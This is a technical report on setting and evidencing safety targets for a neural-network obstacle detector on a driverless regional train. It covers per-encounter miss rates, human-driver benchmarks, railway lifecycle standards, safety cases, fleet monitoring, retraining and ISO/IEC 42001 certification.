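Counting only the images that contain an obstacle helps, but it still doesn't show how often the detector misses an obstacle throughout an encounter. Suppose two detectors each miss the person in 10% of these images. The first loses each person in an occasional image and detects them again a tenth of a second later, so it misses hardly any encounters. The second fails to detect one person in ten in any image, perhaps because of a grey coat, so it misses 10% of encounters. The developer therefore has to score the detector over each whole approach to an obstacle, not image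 by image.

Railways have no agreed measure for obstacle detection. safe.trAIn (2025), a German research project on AI for a driverless regional train, pointed out that no accepted method connects safety requirements, which do not depend on the technology, to the evidence for a neural network, which consists of machine-learning metrics. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, 2023) argued for a metric designed for main-line railways and proposed a preliminary one for obstacle detection.

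### From encounters to hours

Once misses are counted per encounter, the conversion to an hourly rate is a single multiplication:

missed obstacles per hour = encounters per hour × probability of a miss in one encounter.

If the train encounters one obstacle per 10,000 hours and the detector misses 1% of them, it misses 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ obstacles per hour, which is at the strict end of the SIL 1 band. Both inputs are assumptions, and the encounter rate affects the result as much as the miss probability does. The table keeps the miss probability at 1% and varies the encounter rate. It also shows the results for an operator with ten such trains, each running 4,000 hours a year.

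| Encounter rate | Missed obstacles per hour at 1% | Time between misses, ten trains | Miss probability needed for 10⁻⁷ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 years | 0.01% |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁶ | 25 years | 0.1% |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 10⁻⁷ | 250 years | 1% |

With the same parameters, the network falls just outside SIL 1 on the first line and within SIL 2 on the third. Fencing the busiest two kilometres of track may therefore improve the hourly figure more cheaply than another year of training.

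At one encounter per 10,000 hours, a 1% miss probability is ten times too high for the design target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The developer can close this gap only by taking credit for barriers. If nine in ten missed obstacles would not lead to a death, because they are animals, fallen trees or people who get clear on their own, the rate of fatal accidents is 10⁻⁷ per hour. An assessor will want to see the basis for the nine-in-ten figure. For accidents that could kill several people, the gap is much wider, and the argument would have to rest on how rarely a heavy vehicle blocks the line.

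### How often trains meet obstacles

Two studies contain enough information for a rough check on the assumed encounter rate, although neither set out to measure it.

*Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag and colleagues, 2024) uses a railway operator's records of 921 accidents in one European region between January 2022 and January 2024. The region has about 700 train journeys a day, and the paper assumes that each lasts an hour and a half. This gives roughly 800,000 hours of running and one accident per 870 hours. The operator's categories include thrown stones and branches caught in the overhead wire, which the example detector does not have to report, so the rate of relevant encounters is lower. However, the records leave out every obstacle that the train did not hit.

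Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles*, surveyed 68 Serbian train drivers with an average of 21.7 years of experience. Over their whole careers, the drivers recalled 174 collisions and 569 near misses with trains, objects, road vehicles, people and large animals. If we guess that a driver spends 1,000 hours a year at the controls, this comes to about one event per 2,000 hours. Many drivers gave approximate frequencies rather than counts, and the drivers have probably forgotten some near misses.

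Both estimates suggest that one encounter per 10,000 hours is optimistic for an unfenced line, perhaps by a factor of five or ten. A quiet rural branch might still have a rate that low. The operator of the regional train would need records from its own line, including near misses, before relying on the figure in a safety case. It would also have to keep recording encounters afterwards, because a new housing estate or a popular footpath can change the rate.

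### Targets that others have proposed

Thomas and Conrad report that *Risk analysis for automatic train operation* (Braband, Kinas and colleagues, 2023) sets safety objectives for selected automated driving functions. Most are less strict than SIL 3, which occurs only in exceptional cases, and the lowest is SIL 1. The German work was planned as a semi-quantitative analysis because Germany lacked the data for a full calculation. The analyst assigns each failure to a category of typical accident, gives credit for barriers from fixed tables, and reads the THR from a matrix that experts calibrated against accepted railway systems. This method avoids spurious precision, but its categories are coarse and deliberately cautious.

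safe.trAIn built on this work and settled on a 1% probability of failure on demand. Thomas and Conrad attribute the figure to "additional considerations" without giving the calculation. The worked example above shows one way to reach it: a THR of 10⁻⁶ and one encounter per 10,000 hours. At one encounter per 1,000 hours, the same 1% would imply a THR outside the SIL 1 band. Anyone who borrows the 1% for another line should therefore check the encounter rate first.

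The 1% figure is demanding for a neural network at 610 metres, although it sounds lenient to railway engineers used to signalling with failure rates of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Röhrig and Walter (2025) concluded in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* that safe.trAIn's detector had performed too poorly in tests for its intended use. This was the final report of TÜV Rheinland, which was responsible for the project's safety requirements. Demonstrating 1% takes about 300 representative encounters without a miss.

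### The human driver as a benchmark

A much-discussed alternative is to require the detector to be at least as good as the driver it replaces. One version assumes that a driver makes 10⁻³ errors per hour. Thomas and Conrad call this simplistic, and the per-hour unit is a problem. If the errors are missed obstacles, a driver who encounters one obstacle per 10,000 hours would miss ten times as many as they encounter. If the figure means that a driver gets one task in a thousand wrong, the target becomes a 0.1% miss probability, ten times stricter than safe.trAIn's. But this assumes that spotting a person at 610 metres is a routine task like reading a gauge, at which people nearly always succeed.

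Accident records give a very different picture. Railways record collisions but seldom record the obstacles for which a driver stopped in time, so nobody can simply count the successes. Lahneche and colleagues found an indirect method. They assumed that drivers can never stop in time at night or in a curve, which means that every obstacle there ends in a recorded accident. They also assumed that obstacles are equally common everywhere. If drivers made no difference, daylight on straight track would then have the same share of accidents as of traffic. It had 41.55% of the traffic but only 33.72% of the 611 accidents that the authors could place. The share of collisions that drivers avoid in good visibility is therefore

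1 − (33.72 / 41.55) / (66.28 / 58.45) ≈ 28%,

with a range of 16 to 40% from sampling error. Over all conditions the figure is about 12%.

The real uncertainty is larger than that range. The paper sets the threshold for a curve at a radius of 10 kilometres, but such track is almost straight, deviating by only about 4.5 metres over 300 metres. Drivers can often see along it and may well stop in time, in which case the method underestimates them. Wild animals, one of the most frequent kinds of obstacle in the data, are often more active in the dark, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Four of the paper's six authors also worked for Futurail, a company that develops software for driverless trains and would benefit from a low benchmark. Still, no plausible correction for these problems would raise the estimate from 28% to 99%.

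The table puts the proposals side by side, assuming one encounter per 10,000 hours.

| Basis of the target | Share of encounters missed | Missed obstacles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Braband and colleagues, SIL 3 | 0.01 to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| Driver, one error in 1,000 tasks | 0.1% | 10⁻⁷ |
| safe.trAIn | 1% | 10⁻⁶ |
| Braband and colleagues, SIL 1 | 1 to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Driver in good visibility, Lahneche and colleagues | 72% | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
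| Driver in all conditions, Lahneche and colleagues | 88% | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The last two rows include obstacles that appeared too late for anyone to stop, so they overstate how often a driver fails in the sense defined above. Even so, the targets differ by a factor of several thousand. Better statistics will not resolve this difference, because some proposals are based on how safe a technical function should be and others on how safe the railway is now.

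The legal case for the human benchmark is fairly strong. It rests on the non-regression principle, which Rosić and colleagues trace to the EU's safety directive and to common safety targets that regulators calculate from past performance. They conclude that a detector must do at least as well as a driver and see no strong argument for demanding more. The benchmark also makes practical sense, because if drivers prevent only 12% of collisions, a detector that prevents 50% would save lives. An authority that insists on 99% keeps the worse system in service in the meantime.

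But drivers can also prevent or reduce harm when they cannot stop in time. In the Serbian survey, 77% of the recalled events were near misses, and Danish records for 2019 contain over 1,200 dangerous events without an accident, compared with 199 accidents involving obstacles. These figures are consistent with the 12%, because an event counts as a near miss if a person jumps clear when the horn sounds, even if the train could never have stopped. Lahneche and colleagues acknowledge that late braking also makes a collision less severe. A detector that matched drivers only at stopping in time could therefore make the railway less safe.

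Drivers also know the line. British railway staff interviewed for *Insights from Railway Professionals* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2025) described drivers riding in the cab for weeks or months before being allowed to drive a new route. A driver who knows the line may slow down or sound the horn where children often cross, before any child is visible.

An average can also hide a change in who gets hurt. With lidar and infrared cameras, a detector might find far more people at night than a driver does and so pass the benchmark overall, yet miss a child at a level crossing at noon whom any driver would have seen. The child's family would not accept the better average as a justification, and a court probably would not either. German operating rules require the driver to prevent harm from the train, and safe.trAIn expected the public to want the same of a driverless one. A developer who uses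 the human benchmark should apply it to each slice separately, or at least to those in which drivers do well.

For the regional train, the most defensible target is the 1%, with the driver's performance as a minimum in every slice. The 1% comes from risk estimation, which the common safety method recognises, and it is far stricter than anything the accident data imply about drivers. A German working group has been preparing DIN SPEC 91516, a specification of human performance that may eventually make the minimum easier to state.

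### The price of false alarms

A detector that always reports an obstacle would never miss one, so the safety case must also include the rate of needless braking. Railway engineers traditionally treat every doubtful case as the worst case and stop the train. Rosić and colleagues argue that this principle has limits here, because emergency braking can derail a train and stopping for every detected object would severely disrupt the service. Getting the train moving again also takes much longer with no staff aboard. One union safety officer told Hunter and colleagues that people who don't take the train will drive, which is more dangerous.

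Suppose the operator tolerates one needless emergency stop per 1,000 hours. Its ten trains would make 40 such stops a year and encounter four real obstacles, at a rate of one per 10,000 hours. Ten out of eleven emergency stops would be needless, and staff might come to assume that the next one is too. Even this limit is hard to meet. The camera takes 36 million images in 1,000 hours, so if a false detection in a single image could trigger the brakes, the network could make only one such error in 36 million images.

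Developers usually require an object to appear in several successive images before the train reacts. This removes most brief errors, but the train travels 28 metres each second it waits, so the detector must find the obstacle that much further away. Better classification of objects would also reduce unnecessary braking. Rosić and colleagues found that drivers only sound the horn for a track worker, whom they expect to step aside, but start braking a long way off for a small child. The example detector does not make this distinction, so the train would brake for every maintenance gang unless an application condition required the operator to warn the system of worksites.

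The target for the regional train then has two parts. At up to 100 km/h within its ODD, the detector shall report in time at least 99% of the people and large objects in the train's path that are visible from 610 metres. It shall cause no more than one needless emergency stop per 1,000 hours. Both requirements are verifiable. A developer has to meet them with the same network and threshold, because a detector tuned separately for each test would pass both and still be unfit for service.

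## The evidence due at each stage of the railway lifecycle

Some evidence cannot be collected once the network works. For example, nobody can establish afterwards that the testers chose their images before they knew how the network performed. EN 50126-1 guards against late collection by dividing the life of a railway system into twelve phases, each with its own documents. It covers trains as well as signalling, so it applies in full to the regional train's detector. But it is not specific to any technology, so the developer has to work out what each phase requires for a trained network.

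### The twelve phases

The phase names come from CENELEC's *prEN 50126-1* (2015), the draft of the current edition. The right-hand column applies the phases to the regional train.

| Phase | What the learned component must have ready |
|---|---|
| 1. Concept | Reasons for using machine learning, and a first description of the line, speeds and weather |
| 2. System definition and operational context | The ODD, and the detector's interfaces with the cameras, the map and the brakes |
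| 3. Risk analysis and evaluation | The encounter rate, the definition of a miss and the two-part target |
| 4. Specification of system requirements | Verifiable requirements for each slice, and a validation plan |
| 5. Architecture and apportionment of system requirements | The part of the target that the network itself must meet, and the data specification |
| 6. Design and implementation | Labelled training and test sets, the trained network under a fixed version number, and its results on recorded data |
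| 7. Manufacture | Proof that production cameras give the network the same images as the prototypes did |
| 8. Integration | Tests of the network on the train's own computer, with the real cameras and brakes, including the reaction time |
| 9. System validation | Results from representative encounters on track |
| 10. System acceptance | The safety case, the assessor's report and the application conditions |
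| 11. Operation, maintenance and performance monitoring | Drift monitoring, encounter records and a procedure for retraining |
| 12. Decommissioning | An archive of the data, the parameters and the test results |

The operational design domain (ODD) comes early because both the hazard analysis and the data depend on it. The data specification then turns the ODD into quantities, for example 500 approaches to a person crouching at dusk, recorded in at least five places. A team that records images first and describes them afterwards will tend to write an ODD that fits what it filmed. The test set should follow the same specification but come from other days and places, and the people who train the network should not see it.

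Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, mapped a development process for safe.trAIn onto these phases. They left out manufacture and decommissioning because they saw no need to adjust either for machine learning. This seems too optimistic. If a fitter mounts a camera half a degree off to one side, a person 610 metres away appears more than 5 metres from their true position, and the software may place them outside the train's path. For decommissioning, the *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case*, which the Irish railway regulator (CRR) applies to new projects, requires them to keep their documentation for the equipment's service life plus five years, partly for accident investigations. The training images for a train that runs for 30 years must therefore stay readable for 35.

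### The parts of a safety case

At phase 10, the developer assembles the evidence into a safety case. The safety case has six parts in the 2018 edition of EN 50129 (NEN, 2018).

| Part | Content | For the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition of system | The exact identity and version of everything covered | Versions of the network, its code, the cameras and the ODD |
| 2. Quality management report | Evidence that the quality system works | Control of data and labels, and any AI management-system certificate |
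| 3. Safety management report | Evidence that the developer followed the safety process | The list of hazards, reviews, and the testers' independence from the trainers |
| 4. Technical safety report | Technical evidence that the design is safe | Most of the evidence about the network |
| 5. Related safety cases | The other cases on which this one depends | Cases for the cameras and the on-board computer |
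| 6. Conclusion | The argument that the system is safe enough under stated conditions | The claim that the detector meets both parts of the target |

Part 5 links the suppliers by requiring the developer to fulfil every application condition from a related case or pass it on. If the camera supplier requires a clean window, the train's manufacturer can fulfil the condition by fitting an automatic washer, or pass the duty of daily cleaning on to the operator.

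The technical safety report in Part 4 has sections on correct operation without faults, the effects of faults, external influences, application conditions and safety qualification tests under operational conditions. If a machine-learning component fails to detect a person, the failure is hard to classify under EN 50129, which distinguishes random failures, caused by worn or broken hardware, from systematic failures, caused by human error in specification, design or maintenance. Engineers can calculate a rate for random failures. In the NEN text, systematic failures have no rate, and engineers use the methods listed for the SIL instead.

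If a detector misses a person in a grey coat while all its hardware works, the failure is systematic. Testers can still measure how often this happens, because encounters vary even though the network does not. The 1% target is therefore a measurable rate for a kind of failure that EN 50129 treats as unmeasurable. A supplier who measures 1% would still be wrong to skip the methods that the SIL calls for, because the figure applies only to encounters like those in the test, and the methods give some protection in others. An assessor would also be wrong to ignore the figure, which fits best in the section on correct operation without faults.

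The ODD fits naturally in the section on external influences, because the safety case is valid only within the limits stated there. The listed influences, such as temperature, vibration and electrical disturbance, mostly concern whether equipment keeps working. Low sun changes the network's input even when the camera is working properly, so the developer has to add light and visibility to the list.

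### What changed in 2026

CENELEC approved *EN 50129* (2026) on 20 April 2026. Member countries have until 31 May 2027 to adopt it and until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting national standards, including the 2018 edition. A project that expects acceptance close to May 2029 would do better to start with the new edition.

CENELEC's list of significant changes includes neither the six-part structure nor AI. The new edition updates the requirements for safety qualification tests, tools and cybersecurity, and moves much of the description of the technical safety report into a table. For software it refers to EN 50716. It also has a separate clause on safety reports for Basic Integrity functions, and a column for these functions in the tables of techniques. Both could matter to a supplier whose design keeps the network at Basic Integrity and relies on other equipment for safety.

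The changes to qualification tests are probably the most relevant to a detector, since results under operational conditions are the most convincing evidence for it. The 2018 edition already allows a developer to collect some of these results while the first installation is in service and add them to the safety case afterwards. For a detector that replaces the driver, this makes sense only if someone still watches the track during that period.

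CENELEC kept the scope of EN 50129 limited to signalling. A detector on a train is arguably not signalling, so a safety case that follows EN 50129 should explain why it uses that standard. There are good reasons to use it. EN 50126-1 covers trains and provides for a safety case, and EN 50716 covers on-board software. The Irish checklist, which also applies to vehicles, treats the use of EN 50129 with its companion standards and the common safety method as current best practice. The explanation should go clause by clause. For instance, the analysis of hardware faults transfers easily to a camera, but the list of external influences needs the additions described above.

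### Three levels of safety case

EN 50129 lets a developer divide the evidence among three kinds of safety case so that later projects can reuse some of it. A generic product safety case covers equipment, such as a device that operates signals, regardless of where it will be used. A generic application safety case covers a class of uses, such as an interlocking system for a certain type of station. A specific application safety case covers one installation, such as the interlocking at a particular station.

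Under the NEN text, acceptance of a new installation should build on existing assessments of its generic parts, a practice called cross-acceptance. Specific applications cannot be cross-accepted. A generic application is normally accepted together with its first specific application, so the detector would have to be accepted on a real line before any of its assessments could be reused.

The detector's cameras, computer and code fit the first level well. The code does the same arithmetic on every railway. The trained parameters belong at the second level because their miss probability depends on the ODD, which defines the class of uses there, for example unfenced regional lines at up to 100 km/h in daylight and dry weather. The third level contains the evidence about one line and one type of train: that the line lies within the ODD, how often obstacles occur there, and how the manufacturer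 has mounted and aligned the cameras.

### Reusing the detector on a second line

Once the detector has been accepted on its first line, the operator may want to run it on another. The operator could carry the ODD over as application conditions, so that any line that meets them may use the detector. CENELEC defines application conditions broadly enough to allow this, and its examples include speed limits, maintenance intervals and environmental conditions.

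The plan fails if the two lines have different mixes of encounters within the same ODD. The overall miss probability is an average over slices,

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃,

where each *w* is a slice's share of encounters and each *p* is its miss probability. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is plausible.

| Slice | Missed | Share on first line | Share on second line |
|---|---|---|---|
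| Standing adults in the open | 0.3% | 70% | 55% |
| People at level crossings | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| People partly hidden by plants | 8% | 5% | 20% |
| **Missed overall** | | **0.86%** | **2.0%** |

The same network meets the 1% target on the first line but has twice that miss rate on the second, although the operator has respected every condition. One remedy is to require 1% in every slice, which keeps the average at or below 1% whatever the mix. If demonstrating 1% takes about 300 representative encounters without a miss, demonstrating it in 20 slices takes about 6,000. A remedy that needs less test data is an application condition that changes the mix, such as a duty to cut back plants within 5 metres of the track.

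A harder problem is that an application condition can only cover things that the developer knows to matter. A speed limit works as a condition because everyone understands how speed affects stopping distance. But nobody may have considered how the network responds to a noise barrier on which a school has painted life-sized children. The network might brake for the painting every time, or it might fail to distinguish a real child from the painted ones.

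The detector can therefore be reused, but meeting the conditions is not enough to justify reuse. The product case and the results for each slice carry over unchanged. The second line needs its own specific safety case, with a new encounter rate, a recalculated average and some local evidence. A few months in shadow mode would reveal unfamiliar scenery and false alarms. Staged encounters at the most unusual places would test for misses, which shadow running seldom reveals because real obstacles are rare.

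### Trained parameters as application data

Under Clause 8 of EN 50716, which covers application data, the assessor accepts the generic software once, and each new installation needs only a check of its data. Such data are usually parameter values or descriptions of objects along the line. For a door control unit, one of CENELEC's examples, they include the length of the warning sound and the delay before the doors close. Suppliers may be tempted to classify a detector's trained parameters as application data, because a retrained detector would then need only a check of those parameters.

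Parts of the clause are a useful model for retraining, and an assessor would probably welcome a supplier following them. The supplier writes an Application Preparation Plan, which sets out how to produce, test and release the data and can cover a whole class of installations. For safety-related software, the supplier also analyses what could go wrong in that process. The data are tested in a simulated environment and then in the complete installation, and a release note lists the restrictions on their use.

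The analogy between configuration data and network weights fails because the weights cannot be checked one by one. An engineer can confirm on site that a signal stands at kilometre 7.2, as the data state, but a single weight doesn't describe anything outside the network that it could be compared with. The generic software also differs. A door controller has a defined behaviour before its data are loaded, and the data adjust that behaviour within limits that an assessor has approved. A network does nothing useful until it has parameters, and different parameters could make the same network perform an unrelated task.

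A note in Clause 8 of the CENELEC standard also more directly rules out treating trained parameters as application data. It distinguishes such data from application software, which determines how the system should respond to its inputs and must meet the same requirements as any other software. Trained parameters determine that response, so they count as software under this distinction.

Clause 8 also allows a supplier to verify the tool that produces the data instead of verifying the data. This works for a program that converts a track plan into a table, because a correct program and a correct plan give a correct table. But a training program can have no errors and still produce a poor detector, even from thorough, accurate labels.

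Parts of the detector qualify as application data, including the digital map, the outline of the train's path and the camera mounting angles. The detection threshold is a borderline case. It affects every encounter, even though it looks like a harmless setting, so the supplier should freeze it together with the weights.

### How safe.trAIn joined the lifecycles

EN 50126-1 has no separate cycle for collecting data, training and testing. Zeller and colleagues at Siemens tried to connect that cycle to the railway phases. They started from MLOps, the software industry's practice of developing, releasing and monitoring machine-learning software in a continuous loop, and added the safety work that MLOps lacks.

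Their process has three strands. The system strand runs from domain analysis, which produces the ODD, to the train in operation. The data strand covers data preparation, network design, training and verification. The safety strand runs from hazard analysis through the safety case and its assessment to monitoring in service. The scheme is valuable because it shows what each strand passes to the others. Both the hazard analysts and the people preparing the data receive the ODD. The choice of network affects the safety argument, because different techniques need different arguments. The network's verification results become evidence in the safety case. If the results are inadequate, the team can return to any stage of the data strand.

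The safety analysts draw a combined tree of faults and deficiencies, which includes missed detections by a detector that has no fault as well as failures such as a broken camera. The deficiencies would include AI safety concerns such as label errors. The team also keeps the safety argument as a diagram that connects each claim to its evidence, which makes it easier to see what a new network affects.

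Testing moves from the network alone to the complete software in simulation, then to the real computer and sensors, and finally to the track. Track tests begin in shadow mode. After the detector passes validation in that mode, it takes control of the train for further tests.

This is a plan, with no results from a working version, and Zeller and colleagues listed an open problem at most stages. They did not know which measurements would support the safety argument, how to adapt the safety case automatically when the data change, or how an assessor could reuse earlier results for a changed system. Frequent updates depend on solving the last two problems. Zeller and colleagues also noted that without a railway standard for assessing machine learning, nobody could be sure what the safety argument had to contain.

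### What the independent assessor checks

Before acceptance, the railway organisation that will use the system needs five things under EN 50129: the system requirements, the results of the risk assessment, the safety requirements, the safety case and the independent safety assessor's report. The safety case may refer to detailed evidence without including it, but the assessor must be able to see that evidence. For the detector, this should include the images and labels, because the assessor cannot tell from a summary of the data set that a crouching child has been labelled as a bush.

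Weits and Stanghellini (2019), in *Misuse of safety cases*, quote EN 50126-1 as requiring the assessor to evaluate both the process and its outcomes, and to inspect the work at various phases. Both are signalling practitioners, and they would like assessors to concentrate on the process. That is reasonable for signalling, where a sound process usually leads to a sound product. With a trained network, the outcome deserves at least as much attention, because two training runs on the same data, differing only in their random starting values, can produce networks that differ in which people they fail to detect.

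Ireland's approval process is one example of how a detector might be approved in stages. CRR's *Guidance on Application for Authorisation and Application for Acceptance for Heavy Rail* (2023) divides a project into six successive stages, or five for some vehicle authorisations, though applicants may combine or omit some of them. At the first stage, before the call for tenders, the regulator already expects a safety plan. For the last three stages, the checklist requires a specific application safety case, and a generic one is not enough.

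Irish law provides for temporary acceptance of vehicles for tests on the working railway, temporary acceptance for service under conditions, and full acceptance. The regional train could use all three. During tests, a driver would control the train while the detector ran in shadow mode, so the safety case would only have to show that the detector could not interfere. In conditional service, the detector could apply the brakes while a driver remained at the front. Full acceptance would allow the train to run without a driver at the front. Each step would supply evidence for the next, so the regulator would not have to rely on a single decision.

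Trains on the EU's main network also need authorisation under European law. According to CRR's *Authorisation to Place in Service*, either the national regulator or the EU Agency for Railways (ERA) can grant it if the vehicle will run only in Ireland. ERA's guidelines have an article on temporary authorisation for tests, so a first step on open track is not unique to Ireland.

The CRR checklist dates from February 2021 and contains no item on training data. Several of its general items are demanding for a detector all the same:

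- The applicant must look for hazards in three ways: with structured checklists, from past accidents and in expert workshops. The workshops matter most here, because a driverless train has few past accidents to learn from.
- Tests must cover the limits of the environmental conditions and show that the system degrades safely beyond them. If fog thickens past the ODD's limit, the train has to slow down or stop.
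- The safety case must report what the project has achieved. A plan to collect more night images next winter does not count.
- The applicant must define how it will monitor safety once the system is in service.

An expert must review the safety case for completeness and plausibility before it goes to the regulator, which can return a defective application. The supplier of a detector would benefit from choosing a reviewer who understands machine learning, because a signalling expert might not notice that the case lacks a data specification.

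### Watching a fleet for drift

After acceptance, the operator must follow the monitoring procedures in the safety case. Counting misses, the most obvious procedure, is useless for the regional train. The operator's ten trains run a combined 40,000 hours a year and, with a 1% miss probability, miss about one obstacle in 25 years. If drift raised the probability to 10%, the first miss would still take two and a half years on average, and the operator might learn of it only from a collision.

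The fleet passes many more people and vehicles that are not obstacles, such as passengers on platforms and cars waiting at level crossings. The network has to detect them before the rest of the software can rule them out. If each train passes 20 an hour, the fleet passes 800,000 a year. The operator can record how far away the network first detects each one and look for changes. If the distance shrinks on one train, the likely cause is a dirty or misaligned camera, but if it shrinks on every train at once, the surroundings or the software have probably changed. This monitoring tracks trends over weeks, whereas a runtime monitor checks each image as it arrives.

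The detection distance is only a trustworthiness indicator. The network could keep detecting passengers who stand upright in good light on a platform while getting worse at detecting someone crouching beside a hedge. Staged encounters can partly fill this gap. Suppose the operator places dummies on a closed section of track 50 times each season and raises the alarm after three misses in a season. A detector that still misses 1% of the dummies would trigger a false alarm in about 1% of seasons. If the miss rate had risen to 10%, the alarm would be raised in 89% of seasons, but a rise from 1% to 2% would usually go unnoticed.

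The safety case should also state what happens after an alarm. EN 50716 requires measures in proportion to the risk while engineers investigate a problem. For a detector, the simplest measure is to lower the train's speed. If the reliable detection distance falls from 610 to 400 metres, the train can still stop in time if it runs at 80 km/h instead of 100. If the safety case already contains this rule, the operator can apply it the same day without changing the software.

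### Retraining as a modification

The supplier will eventually want to retrain the network. Zeller and colleagues give three reasons: faults found in service, changes in the surroundings, and new legal requirements such as additional mandatory tests. Under EN 50129, the supplier must assess how every change affects safety. If a change could affect safety, the supplier repeats the relevant part of the lifecycle to the same standard as for a new design and updates the safety case.

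EN 50716 requires the supplier to classify a change as major or minor, with reasons, before work on it begins. For SIL 1 to SIL 4, the Assessor evaluates this decision. The whole standard applies to a major change, but only the maintenance clause applies to a minor one. In conventional software, a change is often minor because it affects one component and the engineers can show that the others do not depend on that component. Retraining usually alters every parameter in the network, so the engineers cannot confine the change to one part of it. The supplier should assume that retraining is a major change unless there is strong evidence to the contrary.

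The supplier has to compare the old and new networks encounter by encounter and explain the new misses to the assessor, because a better overall score does not show whether the new network misses people or objects that the old one found. Suppose the old network misses 90 of 10,000 recorded encounters and the new one misses 70. If they share only 40 of these misses, the new network misses 30 people or objects that the old one found, and all 30 could be children.

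CRR requires applicants to add up the smaller changes since the last approval, so a supplier cannot avoid reassessment by retraining in small steps and describing each as insignificant. In Ireland, maintenance that merely restores the original performance does not usually need new acceptance. This exemption suits replacing a scratched camera window, but not retraining a network. Even if retraining restores the performance, it changes the design, and the tests of the old design do not apply to the new one.

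Not all the evidence expires at once. The table shows what would survive three common changes to the regional train.

| Evidence | Retrained network | New camera model | Second line within the ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and target | Remains valid | Remains valid | Needs the new encounter rate |
| Verification of the code | Remains valid | Needs new checks of the camera interface | Remains valid |
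| Analysis of hardware faults | Remains valid | Expires for the camera | Remains valid |
| Recorded test encounters | Reusable with the new network | Reusable only if the images are equivalent | Reusable, with local additions |
| Test results | Expire | Expire | Remain valid for each slice |
| Robustness scores and similar indicators | Expire | Expire | Need a check against local images |
| Assessor's report | Needs renewal for the network | Needs renewal for the camera and the network | Needs a new report on the specific application |

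Recorded sensor data stays useful longer than any other evidence, because the supplier can run a new network on it overnight. The old network's results are not evidence about the new one. Changing the camera can make the recordings less useful too, so it is worse for the evidence than changing the network, even though it seems like a smaller change. Train operators keep vehicles for decades and camera makers replace their models every few years, so the camera will change several times in the life of a train.

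Some evidence also goes out of date even if the train is unchanged, because the line and its surroundings change. The operator should review the encounter rate and the operational design domain on fixed dates.

### Frequent updates and slow reassessment

Machine-learning developers like to release improvements often, but railway approval discourages this. Zeller and colleagues observe that conventional railway software changes only every few months or years because reassessment takes so long. If reassessment takes nine months and the supplier retrains its network every three months, three newer networks will be ready by the time the first enters service.

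Weits and Stanghellini report that any change after assessment invalidates the safety case unless the developer can show that it is insignificant, which is hard in practice. Developers therefore have an incentive to leave the approved version alone. In one example, the software made a small error in calculating approach distances. Rather than correct it and reopen the safety case, the project team restricted how signallers could cancel a route, and the restriction stayed in force for a long time. They admit to simplifying and exaggerating their examples, so their account is based on experience rather than measurement. But the incentive is real, and it is dangerous when the system is a detector. An operator could know that the neural network has trouble with a new type of high-visibility jacket and keep using the network because its replacement is still being assessed.

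Their solution is to keep the safety records continuously up to date, so that the developer can produce a current safety case from them at any time. This would help with a learned component and is close to what safe.trAIn intended. It reduces the time people spend on documents, but testing a new network still takes as many encounters, and the assessor must still judge the results.

A realistic compromise for the regional train is one planned release a year, with speed restrictions to cover problems in between. The supplier and the assessor could agree in advance on the test recordings, the limits for each slice and how to treat new misses. The assessor would examine this procedure thoroughly once, then check each year's results against it. The test recordings would need regular additions, because developers who see the results each year will gradually fit the network to the recordings. Security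 patches to the operating system should follow a separate path, so that urgent ones do not have to wait for the next network release.

EN 50716 also has rules for releases. The supplier must be able to reproduce every release, which for a network means storing the parameters, because repeating the training may not give exactly the same values. The software must identify its own version, and the supplier must know which version each train carries. These rules exclude a detector that keeps learning in service, since each train would soon have a different network that no one had assessed. The operator must also be able to return to the previous release. This is a safeguard only while the previous network still suits the cameras and the line, so the supplier should include that network in the seasonal tests.

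## What an AI management-system certificate adds to a safety case

A supplier that releases a new neural network every year has to handle data, tests and changes the same way each time, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is a sign that it can. The certificate and the records behind it can support a safety case's quality and safety management reports, but they cannot show how often the detector misses a person. Their main value is that good records make the test results more believable.

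### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of a detector supplier

The certifiable requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10, and Annex A lists 38 controls, according to Bajpai's *ISO 42001 Requirements*. Under clause 4, the supplier defines the scope of its management system. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* confirms that the scope can be a single department. A company could therefore certify only the department that runs a customer chatbot, then cite the certificate when marketing an obstacle detector. The assessor should check that the scope covers everyone who records or labels the images and everyone who trains or releases the network.

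Clause 6 covers risk assessment, which Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements* describes as a consistent, recorded process for identifying what could go wrong, how serious and likely it is, and which risks need action. An annex to Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) lists the complexity of the environment, the level of automation and the readiness of the technology among the sources of risk. All three apply to a driverless train on an unfenced line.

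However, the supplier sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. NIST, the US standards institute, matches these clauses to a provision in its framework that bases the level of risk management on "the organization's risk tolerance". If no contract or law specifies the 1% target, a supplier could decide that missing 5% of encounters is acceptable, test consistently against that figure and still satisfy the clause. The train's manufacturer should therefore put the target in the contract so the supplier has to include it in its criteria.

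The supplier must also assess how its system could affect people and society. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), a companion standard, covers where the system is used, the people it directly affects, its failures and its foreseeable misuse. Most of the people the detector directly affects are beside the track rather than on the train. An impact assessment might show that wheelchair users at level crossings are at particular risk, and the testers could then add them as a separate slice of the test data. Railway hazard analysis can overlook who is likely to be hit because it usually starts from functions and accidents.

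Clause 8 requires the supplier to repeat both assessments at planned intervals and whenever a significant change occurs. Retraining should count as a significant change, but the supplier decides whether it does. The standard gives little help with checking the new network, and the AIQI Consortium knows of no widely adopted standard for keeping performance consistent when a developer retrains a model. The railway side has to supply the encounter-by-encounter comparison of the old and new networks' misses.

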